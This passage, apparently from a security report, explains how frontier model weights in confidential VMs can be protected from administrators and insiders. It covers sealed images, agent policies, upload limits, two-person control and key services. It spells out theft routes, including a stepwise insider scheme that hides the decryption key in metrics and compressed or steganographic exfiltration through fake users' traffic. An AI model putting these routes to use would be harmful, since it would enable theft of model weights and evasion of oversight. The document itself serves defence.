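Kubernetes has a similar tool, the "exec" command, which starts a program in a running container (a package of a program and the files it needs). A cluster administrator without an account in the CVM can use it to open a shell in the model's container. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for Kubernetes lists cluster administrators among those who should not be able to see the weights, but they can if exec works.

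Debuggers read a program's memory by design. Some profilers, which engineers use to diagnose slow programs, record data as well as timings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about CVMs that can decrypt weights while in debug mode. If a key service accepts such a CVM, an attacker can probably also decrypt the weights outside the protected environment.

When a program crashes, the operating system may save the program's memory to a file called a crash dump. If the program crashes while loading the model, the dump can contain both the weights and the key that decrypts them. If the dump is saved to an unencrypted disk, the host administrator can read it too.

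Logs are too small to hold the model's weights, but the 32-byte key that decrypts them fits on one line. The host administrator usually has the encrypted weights already, so a single log entry that includes the key by mistake can expose the whole model.

Administrators can also gain access through settings that the host supplies at start-up. Many cloud images contain a program that fetches user accounts, login keys and scripts from the host. The image hash stays the same whatever the host sends, because these settings are not part of the image.

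GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210*, a vulnerability database entry, describes a related weakness in Kata Containers, open-source software that runs containers inside small virtual machines. Before version 3.31.0, the software's default settings let anyone starting a container change the guest's kernel options and turn on a debug console. The entry describes an attack from the guest on the host, but such a console would also give access to a CVM. The CPU's report can cover kernel options, so a strict release policy would catch this change.

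An insider can also exploit a flaw in the serving software. The attack may arrive in a user's request, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the host can also send malformed replies to programs in the CVM that contact outside services. Model files can also carry attacks. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker could use a poisoned model on Google's Vertex AI platform to steal a customer's other models.

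| Route | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shell | An open login port; login records | No login service, shell or user passwords in the image |
| Cluster exec | Exec entries in the cluster's audit log | An agent policy that refuses the request |
| Debuggers and profilers | Debug status in the attestation report; one program tracing another | No such tools in the image; no key release in debug mode |
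| Crash dumps | Large new files after a crash | Dumps off; a short error code instead |
| Logs | Free text, or long random-looking strings | A fixed list of fields that may leave the CVM |
| Host's start-up settings | Accounts or scripts that are not in the image | Ignore all settings that attestation does not cover |
| Flaw in the serving software | Repeated crashes; connections to unknown addresses | Fast patching, few features, separate programs with few rights |

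An administrator who controls the cluster can often delete its audit log, so the log should also go to a system that this person cannot change.

### An image with no login and a disk that cannot change

The most direct remedy is to leave administrative tools out of the virtual machine's image. If the image has no login service, for example, a stolen password or login key is useless. NVIDIA's design for Kubernetes uses a stripped-down guest without a standard Linux distribution and starts it with a small, purpose-built program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting with an empty image, adding only the libraries the model needs and auditing each one.

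Removing the shell protects less against an intruder who enters through a software flaw, because most model-serving programs run on the Python interpreter, which can do almost anything a shell can and has to stay. The deployer should therefore also limit the serving program's rights so that it cannot become root, read other programs' memory or open new connections to the outside.

The disk must also remain unchanged after the builder produces the image. Linux can check this with a hash tree. The builder divides the disk into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. A block holds 128 hashes, so the builder packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one hash remains. A 10-gigabyte disk has about 2.4 million blocks, with four levels of hash blocks above them.

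The final hash goes into the kernel's start-up options, which attestation covers. When the kernel reads a block from the disk, it checks the block against the tree, and the read fails if someone has changed even a single byte.

Programs still need somewhere to write temporary files. This space should be in the CVM's memory, so that its contents disappear at shutdown, and the kernel should block programs from being run from it. Some serving software compiles code at runtime, which can conflict with this rule, so the deployer may have to compile that code in advance and include it in the image.

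A disk that software treats as read-only may still accept changes. Lutra Security's *Kata Container to Guest micro VM privilege escalation* (2026) describes a flaw in Kata Containers before version 3.27.0, when used with the hypervisor Cloud Hypervisor. A container user could modify the guest's file system and then run code as root in the virtual machine. The virtual disk itself should therefore reject writes.

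### An agent policy that refuses commands

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs Kubernetes containers in CVMs, using Kata Containers. The host still has to start and stop the containers, so it sends requests to a program in the CVM called the Kata agent. The agent policy defines which requests the agent may carry out. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, the project also has two policies for checking hardware evidence and releasing secrets, but the key service enforces those outside the CVM.

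Kata Containers' *Kata Agent Policy* explains how the check works. Suppose a cluster administrator uses exec to open a shell next to the model:

1. Software on the host sends the agent a request of the type ExecProcess.
2. The agent passes the request to a policy engine in the CVM.
3. The engine looks for a rule named after this type of request that returns "true". A rule can compare the command with a list, for example to allow one health check and nothing else.
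4. If no rule returns "true", the policy's default value for the request applies. If the policy has no default value, the agent refuses.

Deployers have to set up request restrictions deliberately. The standard build of Kata Containers omits the policy feature, and when a builder includes it, the default policy allows every request.

The documentation also contains a sample policy that blocks exec and allows everything else. This policy is unsafe for a CVM because a host administrator could send a SetPolicy request to replace it with one that permits exec, or a CreateContainer request to start their own container beside the model.

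Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* recommends a stricter base policy for confidential containers that refuses exec, policy changes, and ReadStream, the request through which the host reads a container's output. A good policy must also specify which containers may start and with which commands. Kata Containers has a tool that generates such a policy from a deployment file, but according to its documentation, users should review the result.

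The host delivers the policy, so it could deliver a weaker one. Contrast, a confidential-container product from Edgeless Systems, prevents this by putting a hash of the start-up data, including the policy, into a field of the CPU's report. A program in the CVM checks that the data matches the hash. The host fills in that field when it starts the CVM, so the key service also has to compare the hash with an approved value.

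Edgeless Systems lists gaps in Contrast's policy check. The host can start the containers in any order or leave some out, and it can omit environment variables, which programs use as settings. So if a container filters what leaves the CVM, the serving program should refuse to run without that container. The check also doesn't cover the contents of some attached storage, including files with settings and secrets.

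The default policy meant to block exec did not work in version 1.9.0 of Red Hat's software, according to the company's bug report *OSC 1.9.0*. Red Hat resolved the bug and, according to its *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments*, made a secure policy the default in version 1.11. Deployers should test that exec fails on their own system after every update.

A more serious flaw affected Kata Containers from version 3.4.0 to 3.28.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, reports that the policy for copying files let an untrusted host write anywhere in the guest's workload image. The host could overwrite a program and steal data, even from a CVM. A measurement taken at launch would not show the change. OSV's *CVE-2026-64676* reports agent calls that skipped the policy check. Those calls could only slow the workload down, and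 only if the deployer had enabled an optional feature.

### A small loader with one connection

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the protected environment as a model loader instead of a general-purpose server. It obtains the key, decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers requests. One image can serve many models, so it rarely has to change. The image must contain no secrets, because anyone who has it can inspect its contents. All traffic goes through one fixed tunnel to programs on the host, which forward it to services such as the key service.

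The interface for users should be just as narrow, accepting only a prompt and a few settings and returning only the model's answer. Serving programs may offer calls that load another model or fetch a file from a web address. The deployer should remove these calls, because a password would protect them only until an insider obtained it.

A separate small program should request the weight key, decrypt the weights, pass them to the server, erase the key and exit before the server accepts its first request. In NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, the container that serves the model receives the key itself, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in it could obtain the key if the container has kept it. With a separate program, a flaw in the server could still expose the decrypted weights, which the server needs to run, but the attacker would have to copy out a terabyte of weights instead of a 32-byte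 key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want cloud companies to restrict their own operators. A cloud company can avoid installing control programs in customers' virtual machines and limit access to the interfaces that duplicate or reconfigure those machines. Amazon designed its Nitro system to exclude its operators entirely, and an outside company verified the design. Without outside verification, customers can't easily check such restrictions. The restrictions also cover only the cloud company's staff, so the developer has to impose similar limits on its own engineers.

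### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a working service built to have no guest administrators. The service runs on Apple's own chips and handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It is meant to keep users' data secret, including from Apple's staff, but most of the same measures would protect model weights.

Apple left out remote shells and interactive debugging, even for use during outages. The servers have no general logging system, and only log entries and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave them. Every program must be on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running, and the system blocks programs from creating new code in memory. At each restart, the server generates a new random key for its data disk, which makes the old contents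 unreadable.

Apple still decides what goes on the list, so it lets outsiders check. It records measurements of all the code in a public log that it cannot alter without detection, and it promises to publish each software image within 90 days. Users' devices send data only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with full rights, and it also invites reports of attacks through internal interfaces.

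A developer that uses NVIDIA GPUs can copy much of this, using the key service in place of the users' devices. It could publish its image, since a well-designed loader contains no secrets. The developer has less control than Apple over the layers below, because other companies make the chips, the firmware and parts of the driver.

### What operators give up

During an outage, engineers normally log in, look at the running programs and try a fix. Apple considers this access dangerous even when engineers mean no harm, because someone backing up a failing server can accidentally copy private data. On a sealed server, engineers see only metrics chosen in advance, and their main remedy is to restart the server or replace the image.

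If the existing metrics do not explain the fault, the team has to add a new metric, build a new image and get it approved. Under RAND's stricter levels, which include a 24-hour delay, this takes more than a day. Meanwhile, engineers can try to reproduce the fault on a test server with debugging tools and a public model. Faults that appear only with the real weights or real users' requests may remain unexplained.

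Investigating a break-in is also harder. Investigators usually copy a suspect server's memory, but a sealed CVM has no tool for this, and the copy would contain the weights anyway. Restarting the server destroys any evidence in memory. The deployer therefore needs to collect network records and key-release records outside the CVM before anything goes wrong.

Some teams will want an emergency image with a shell. If the key service releases the production key to it, everyone who can start that image is a guest administrator. An emergency image should therefore work only with test weights.

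### Outbound bandwidth limits as the fallback

If someone gets into the guest despite these measures, the size of the weights is still an obstacle. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed in 2024 to limit the total data leaving the inference servers, so that even an attacker in full control of the servers could not get the weights out. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and expected them eventually to be low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult.

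The time needed for a copy is

T = 8S / (k × r)

where S is the size in bytes, k is how many times smaller compression makes the file, and r is the rate in bits per second. One terabyte leaves in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and in about 9 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Size of the copy | 10 gigabits per second | 10 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second from each of 100 servers |
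|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 13 minutes | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| 250 GB (4 times smaller) | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days | 33 minutes |
| 62.5 GB (16 times smaller) | 50 seconds | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 GB (100 times smaller) | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |

The lower rate is realistic for a service that produces only text. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. Ignoring busy periods and network overhead, 10 megabits per second would then be enough for 3.6 million users. If each user also received one image a day, the same bandwidth would serve only about 70,000.

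Text also compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes using this to set a stricter limit without affecting users. The most capable model would send only a few bits to answer questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text.

The limit has to be on network equipment outside the CVM, because a guest administrator could remove one inside it. This separates the ability to read the weights, which the guest administrator has, from the ability to raise the limit, which the network's administrators have, unless one person holds both roles.

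The limit on outgoing data must also cover every route out, including backups, logs and management networks. It does not stop someone from carrying out a drive. Thiergart and colleagues require larger transfers between their enclaves to use encrypted physical media, so those drives need their own guards and records.

A limit on outbound bandwidth also doesn't help if the weight key leaks and the thief already has the encrypted file. A 32-byte key takes about 26 microseconds to send at 10 megabits per second. Operators often keep the encrypted weights in cloud storage outside the zone the limit covers, in which case the limit protects much less than it appears to.

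### Compression, splitting and hidden data

Brown and colleagues studied how far a thief could compress a model. Ordinary compression has to leave the model fast enough to use, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They call this 16-fold compression, though the figures give about 14-fold. They then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

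The evidence for larger models is weaker. Compressing a 7-billion-weight model to about 1.5 bits per weight cut its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it received much less repair training. Their highest estimate, a 160-fold compression of a 70-billion-weight model, is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

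These ratios start from 16 bits per weight. If a developer already serves a model at 4 bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits makes it only about 3.5 times smaller. A 16-fold reduction is therefore a cautious planning assumption in most cases, although it would be reckless to assume no reduction at all.

A thief can evade a limit on each server's outgoing traffic by splitting the copy of the weights across many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. At 10 megabits per second each, they would send a terabyte in 80 seconds. The deployer therefore has to limit the combined outgoing traffic of all servers that hold the model. It also has to limit the daily total, because a thief can spread the copy over months and avoid triggering any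 alarm that reacts only to sudden peaks.

If the defender inspects outgoing traffic, the thief has to hide the weights in ordinary answers to fake users. Brown and colleagues model a service with 100 million daily users, 200,000 of them fake, and assume that a tenth of the text sent to the fake users can carry hidden data. They estimate that stealing a 3.6-terabyte model would take about 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.25% to 83%. However, the small model they compressed lost about eight points on MMLU at nearly that level of compression, so the thief might get a noticeably worse model.

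Rinberg and colleagues propose recomputing the answers on a separate server. A model picks its words partly at random, but the checking server can repeat the choice with the same random seed and flag words that the model was unlikely to have produced. On a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. At about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The checking server needs the weights too, so it must also be protected from its administrators.

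Brown and colleagues also tested a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy of the weights was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second for the layer they tested, and it survived further training, though they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. Investigators could use the watermark to identify the server a stolen copy came from, but it does not prevent theft.

### The insider who approves the image

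The main objection to sealed guests is that they don't solve the insider problem but move it to whoever decides what the guest runs. An engineer who gets a hostile image approved doesn't need to log in, because the image can send out the weights itself, and attestation will succeed. The damage can also be wider, since an approved image may run on thousands of servers, while a shell gives access to one. If a new image is the only way to end an outage, the people who approve images may get used to rushing approvals.

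The objection is right that the power moves to the people who control the image, but this has practical advantages. A guest administrator can act alone, within seconds, and then delete the traces. A hostile image has to exist as a file before it can do harm, so colleagues can examine it beforehand and investigators afterwards. The developer can require a second approver and a waiting period for each image, which would be unworkable for each command an engineer types during an outage. Fewer people also need the power. A company might have 40 engineers on call for its servers but only four who can approve an image.

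These advantages depend on no single engineer being able to write, approve and release an image. An engineer who can do all three still has root access, and sealing the guest only makes it slower to use. A limit on outbound traffic would still delay a hostile image that tried to send the weights, but not one that sent the much smaller key.

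## Administrators who control keys, software images and release rules

A person can obtain a model's weights without logging in to a server that runs it, even when the chips work as designed. They can get a harmful software image approved, loosen the release policy until an unprotected machine qualifies, or copy the decryption key out of the key service.

### NVIDIA's table of parties

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for virtual machines places malicious guest images and compromised attestation or key-release administrators outside the scope of confidential computing. It also divides a deployment among seven parties.

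| Party | Controls | The others trust it to | It should not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the guest image, key-release policy | Define the approved workload and protect the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Rules for data, list of approved users | Decide what may enter the service and what the service may log | Plaintext weights, model keys, model internals |
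| Platform operator | Host, firmware updates, CVM launch, network, storage | Keep the service available and launch CVMs correctly | Plaintext weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Start-up code in the image, attestation client, measurement tools | Implement the protection correctly and patch it | Production model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
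| Application developer | Gateway, application logic, handling of prompts | Follow the data owner's rules | Model keys, plaintext weights |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, verifier and release policies, key store settings | Enforce the policy correctly and keep an audit record | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts and files | Send authorised inputs to approved applications | Model internals, administrative control |

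The row for the key-release authority does not rule out access to keys or weights, because this authority decides who receives the key.

The model provider controls both the guest image and the release policy. This is a reasonable division of duties between companies, because the provider owns the weights and has no reason to steal them. But one of its employees might, and the table does not divide duties within a company, so the provider has to divide them among its own staff.

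### One engineer with three powers

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer can merge code into the program that loads the model, sign the finished image and add the image's hash to the approved list. The theft could go like this:

1. The engineer adds a few lines that split the 32-byte weight key into four 8-byte pieces and report them as request identifiers among the server's ordinary metrics.
2. The engineer builds the image, signs it and adds its hash to the list.
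3. A server starts the image. The chips' reports are genuine and the hash is on the list, so the key service releases the key.
4. The engineer copies the four identifiers from the metrics system, joins them and decrypts a copy of the weights from the company's storage.

Attestation passes in step 3, but it proves only that the engineer's image is running.

The engineer could also change the release policy instead of using hostile code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who is allowed to edit the decryption policy can, in effect, decrypt the weights. An administrator who can export the key needs neither a hostile image nor a policy change.

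### How many people must collude

One remedy is to have one person merge code, another sign images and a third approve hashes. How much this helps depends on what the key service checks.

| Arrangement | Fewest people who can take the key | How they would do it |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer holds all three powers | 1 | As in the example |
| Three people, but the key service checks only the hash | 1 | The approver builds an image privately and lists its hash |
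| The key service also requires a valid signature, and the approver cannot change that rule | 2 | The signer and the approver use an image that never went through code review |
| An independent builder must also reproduce the image from the merged code | 3 | The signer, the approver and either the builder or the person who merges code |

These numbers hold only if the signer and the approver read the code changes. If they accept changes without reading them, the person who merges code can deceive them and steal the key with no accomplices in every row.

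Two more roles can undo the split. An administrator of staff accounts may be able to reset all three people's passwords or take over their roles, and an administrator of the key service may be able to export the key. Both roles need to be divided in the same way as the original three.

### Approval by two or more people

Requiring two people to approve an action can prevent theft, because the action fails without the second person. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called in 2023 for systems in which nobody has lasting access to critical infrastructure and employees must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic said it had automated this for model weights. An employee must use a physical security key, state a justification and get a second person's authorisation, which expires automatically. For sensitive code,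 the company added extra reviews of some changes, mandatory signatures and designated owners.

Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders, including those discussed here, from the standard's scope. It defined them as people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. The standard's two-party control makes it less likely that one stolen account exposes the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues want to require two people for operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. For operations on model weights, at least one would have to be a custodian who has passed the strictest level of vetting. The NIST control they build on suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not always approve each other's requests. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against a foreign state, which might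 recruit both approvers.

Approvers can also stop paying attention. A company can test for this by occasionally submitting a harmless change that breaks the rules and seeing whether anyone rejects it. It should not count an AI agent as the second approver if the agent runs under the first person's account. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, which gives an insider a reason to make a hostile change look routine.

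### Hardware security modules and split keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. With split control, it carries out sensitive commands only if several custodians take part, for example by inserting their own smart cards.

Custodians can also split a backup of the key. In Shamir's secret sharing, the key K becomes the constant term of a random polynomial modulo a large prime p:

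f(x) = K + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ mod p

Custodian i receives the value f(i). Any k custodians can work out the polynomial and therefore K, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about K. With k = 2, the polynomial is a line that crosses the vertical axis at K. One custodian's point is consistent with every possible K, and a second point determines the line.

A company that splits a key among five custodians and requires three shares to recover it (k = 3) can still recover the key when two custodians are away. However, any of the ten possible groups of three could steal it, and the machine that combines the shares holds the whole key.

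An HSM prevents an administrator from copying the stored key directly, but it does not protect against a bad release policy, because the weight key has to leave the HSM, encrypted for a CVM, every time a server loads the model. If the policy is stored in ordinary software outside the HSM, someone who edits it can have the key sent to a hostile image without any custodian's card. Custodians therefore need to approve policy changes as well as exports and backups.

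### Expiry of old versions

If the hash of a flawed image stays on the approved list, an attacker can start that image, exploit the flaw and obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a protected environment).

An expiry date on each approval prevents this attack once the date has passed, even if nobody remembers to remove the hash. Until then, the team has to withdraw flawed versions by hand. Short approval periods require frequent renewals, which approvers may come to treat as a formality. If one approver can extend the date alone, that person can bring back a vulnerable image without writing any hostile code.

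### Reproducible builds and public logs

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds from the same source code gets an identical image. A second team can then rebuild the image and detect code that the first builder secretly added. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide a typical build into compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the image for the protected environment. All three steps must be reproducible. If they are not, analysts can use binary analysis tools to compare the program with its source, but this is slower and less certain.

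A rebuild prevents theft only if the key service refuses images that the second team has not confirmed. Otherwise it only detects the hostile image, perhaps after the key has been released. It also cannot detect a harmful line in the source code itself, or a tampered compiler that both teams downloaded from the same place. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that build tools for Intel's SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

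A public append-only log records the hash of every approved image, as Apple's log does for Private Cloud Compute. The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree and signs the top hash. In a log of a million images, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular image is included, and a similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains all the older entries. The operator cannot delete an entry without breaking these proofs. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, so outside observers have to compare the signed top hashes they receive.

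A log does not block anything on its own, but it helps prevent misuse if the key service accepts an image only after its hash has been in the log for, say, 24 hours, which gives colleagues time to object. Readers of the log can learn little from a hash unless they can also get the image or its source. The log should also include policy changes, because an insider who loosens the policy may not need a new image.

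Records of key releases can also reveal a theft. If 40 servers started the model one day and the key service released the key 41 times, the extra release needs an explanation. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights, which also gives an insider fewer opportunities.

### Emergency access

Two-person rules can delay an urgent response, and the NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt warns about this where public safety is at stake. Most urgent actions to protect model weights remove access, such as shutting down a server, withdrawing an image or disconnecting the key service. One person can safely be allowed to take these actions alone, since the worst result is an outage.

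Some companies also keep an emergency account that lets one engineer bypass normal approval. Logging its use and alerting people outside the team will reveal abuse, but the engineer can copy out a 32-byte key before anyone reads the alert. The account should therefore expire quickly and be unable to export keys, approve images or change the release policy.

### Who runs the key service

Cloud companies offer key stores that can check attestation themselves, which is the most convenient choice but gives more people a way around the hardware protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, then edits the key's policy so they can decrypt the weights without needing to access a confidential virtual machine. The cloud company's staff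 might also bypass the policy, since they have network and physical access to the key store.

| Location of the key service | Who could bypass it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key store and verifier | The developer's cloud administrators and the cloud company's staff | One policy edit can be enough |
| A machine that the developer controls | The developer's key-service administrators | The developer must protect the keys, secure the connection and check attestation correctly |
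| Inside the protected environment | Whoever approves that environment's software | The key is hard to preserve across restarts |

If a developer runs its own key service, nobody can make hostile policy edits through the cloud account, but the new service also has administrators and a policy that somebody can edit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore overstate the benefit when they write that such a service eliminates the risk of hostile edits. The advantage is that the administrators all work for the developer, which can divide their powers.

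If a developer runs its own key service but relies on the cloud company's verifier, an insider who can make the verifier sign a false result would still receive the key. The developer should check the chips' signed reports itself, against the chip makers' certificates.

RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third location. Some current environments have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run without interruption and keep the key in encrypted memory. When the developer updates the software, the old version has to pass the key to the new one, so whoever approves the new version has the same power as before.

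Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a design for a model that runs on a customer's servers. The customer stores only ciphertext, and the model's owner supplies the key and the policy to a key service that runs in its own CVM. The company, which sells this software, says one policy can replace the separate rules that the infrastructure, application and security teams would normally write. A single policy prevents contradictions between the rules, but it may also let one editor remove a restriction that previously took three teams to remove.

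Its engineers also found that attesting a whole Kubernetes server does not distinguish between its containers. With launch measurements alone, any container on an approved server could request another's secret. The engineers now also tie the key to the container's image and start-up arguments, so an administrator cannot obtain it by starting a different program.

### Parties that distrust each other

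When a developer's confidential model processes a customer's confidential data, each party fears the other's software. NVIDIA writes that the parties do not need unrestricted access to each other's source code, because they can agree on signed files, measurements and a release policy. It adds that sensitive deployments may still require source review or reproducible builds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that every party must be able to audit the source code of the protected program. This stricter rule is better for valuable weights, because a signature identifies who approved a program but not what it does.

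*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to lock the rules in advance. The parties first negotiate a "Commitment Manifest", a file that lists the participants, their programs and data, which program may read what, and who receives each output. One party sends it to an agent in the CVM, which locks it and rejects any replacement. The agent then creates a signing key pair, has the public key included in the CPU's signed report, and signs the manifest with the private key. Each party checks the signatures on the report and the manifest before handing over its code or data. Inside the CVM, every program runs in its own WebAssembly sandbox, with only the connections that the manifest allows.

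Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms serve a similar purpose. According to Thijsman and colleagues, their rules are stored in an outside governance service based on a distributed ledger, and participants or administrators can vote to change the rules. In a two-way confidential VM, nobody can change the rules until the machine shuts down.

The evidence comes from an unaudited prototype that runs on AMD CPUs without a GPU. The prototype does not verify participants' identities cryptographically when they submit code or data. A small image-recognition model took 14% longer than in an ordinary virtual machine, while database inserts and lookups ran at about half speed, mostly because of the sandbox. These tests do not show how a large language model would perform.

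The manifest controls which channels exist but not what passes through them, so a program with permission to return results could hide pieces of the weights in those results. The design protects the parties from each other more than it protects a company from its own staff. An insider who decides which manifests the developer accepts could approve a harmful one for the next machine.

### Copies outside the protected server

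These controls apply only to copies of the weights that need the key service. *Picking AI's Brain*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of RAND's work, lists extra, poorly monitored copies among the ways to bypass the main security system. Suppose a developer requires three custodians to release the key for its public service, but 60 researchers can read the storage that holds its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Any one of the 60 can take the last checkpoint, which may be nearly as good as the finished model.

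| Copy | Who can reach it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Cluster administrators and anyone who can run code there | Train inside a protected environment, or isolate the cluster and approve all code |
| Research checkpoints | Researchers and storage administrators | Encrypt them under the same key-release rules; delete those no longer needed |
| Backups | Backup and storage administrators | Back up only ciphertext, and keep the key elsewhere |
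| Unencrypted file left after training | Whoever ran the export | Encrypt it at once and destroy the original |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to close the security gap between training and serving. The cheaper one is to harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready, but the training administrators have access to the unencrypted weights until then. The other is to train the model inside a protected environment, which is slower but means that unencrypted weights never exist outside one.

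Encrypted copies also need protection, because a thief can store one for years in the hope that the key leaks. Changing the key later does not protect a stolen copy, which still opens with the old key.

Research is harder to protect than serving, because researchers want to inspect a model and try new code every day. Thiergart and colleagues would put training, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings inside isolated Weight Enclaves, where they would prohibit interactive coding and require all code to be tested and signed first. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap of May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, though it was planning a mock secure research environment. It also aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.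 Such records would mainly reveal a theft after it had happened, unless the search was fast enough to interrupt it.

Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A developer that does the same can measure the benefit by listing every copy of the weights and the smallest number of people who could steal each one by working together. The lowest number applies to the whole model.

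## Software attacks open to the host administrator

Without opening the case, a host administrator can replace the firmware in the motherboard's flash chip, load CPU microcode (low-level code that controls how the processor carries out instructions), restart the machine, decide when the CVM runs and read any memory outside the protected areas. Using these powers, researchers have found leaks on the path to the GPU that reveal what the driver is doing, but no way to read the weights. They have broken the CPU's protection several times. In the most serious case, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation reports of AMD's Milan processors.

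### Six data paths to the GPU

The driver and the GPU exchange commands, error reports and completion signals, as well as weights, through memory that the host can read. Gu and colleagues traced six data paths between a CVM and one H100 on a server with AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Data path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Instructions from the driver to the processor that manages the GPU | Headers and queue pointers in plaintext, which the host can also alter |
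| Memory transfers with the GSP | Small blocks of driver data | Timing that depends on the size of the transfer |
| Memory faults | Encrypted error reports | A pointer that moves with each error |
| Unified virtual memory | Data that moves automatically between CPU and GPU memory | Queue pointers and completion signals of the channel that sets this up |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | The commands, and completion signals that the host can alter |
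| CUDA | Programs and their data, including weights | Undetermined |

The clearest leak is in the driver's commands to the GSP, whose contents are encrypted but whose headers are in plaintext. Gu and colleagues matched the traffic to 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit, then read the same shared memory from the hypervisor. From there, they could see when the driver sent a command and how many queue slots it used. For commands longer than one slot, that is enough to guess the type with high accuracy.

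The host can also change the pointers that mark which command comes next. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they do not describe carrying out this attack. The message counters in NVIDIA's encryption should make the GPU reject a command that arrives twice or out of order, and an administrator cannot forge a command without the session key.

Over the life of one CVM, the researchers logged 4,394 memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers took clearly longer, so someone who can time the transfers can tell large ones from small ones. This reveals little about a model, because the weights travel through the copy engines and the host can see the size of those transfers anyway.

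The weaknesses in unified virtual memory and memory scrubbing, both of which rely on the GPU's security processor SEC2, are also limited. An administrator might redirect SEC2 to different commands by changing its queue pointers, but SEC2 checks a signature on every command and would reject forged ones. A false completion signal might make the driver reuse GPU memory before SEC2 has erased it, but the host cannot read that memory because it is still inside the compute protected region.

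These leaks reveal activity but not weights. Activity can still be useful to a thief, who needs to know the model's architecture as well as its weights. Researchers reconstructed models in 2020 and 2021 by recording unencrypted traffic on memory and PCIe buses, and a log of commands might give similar clues. Gu and colleagues say that encryption makes such reconstruction harder. The main uncertainty is still CUDA, the closed-source path that carries the weights.

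Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. They recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers and pointers and make commands run in constant time. Newer drivers already have separate keys for memory scrubbing, one of which NVIDIA does not yet use. The researchers suspect that NVIDIA will eventually encrypt the scrubbing commands.

### Why the CPU is the weaker side

The GPU accepts commands from whoever holds the session keys. The CVM holds those keys, along with the weight key and, during loading, the plaintext weights. An administrator who breaks the CPU's protection of the CVM therefore doesn't need to attack the GPU.

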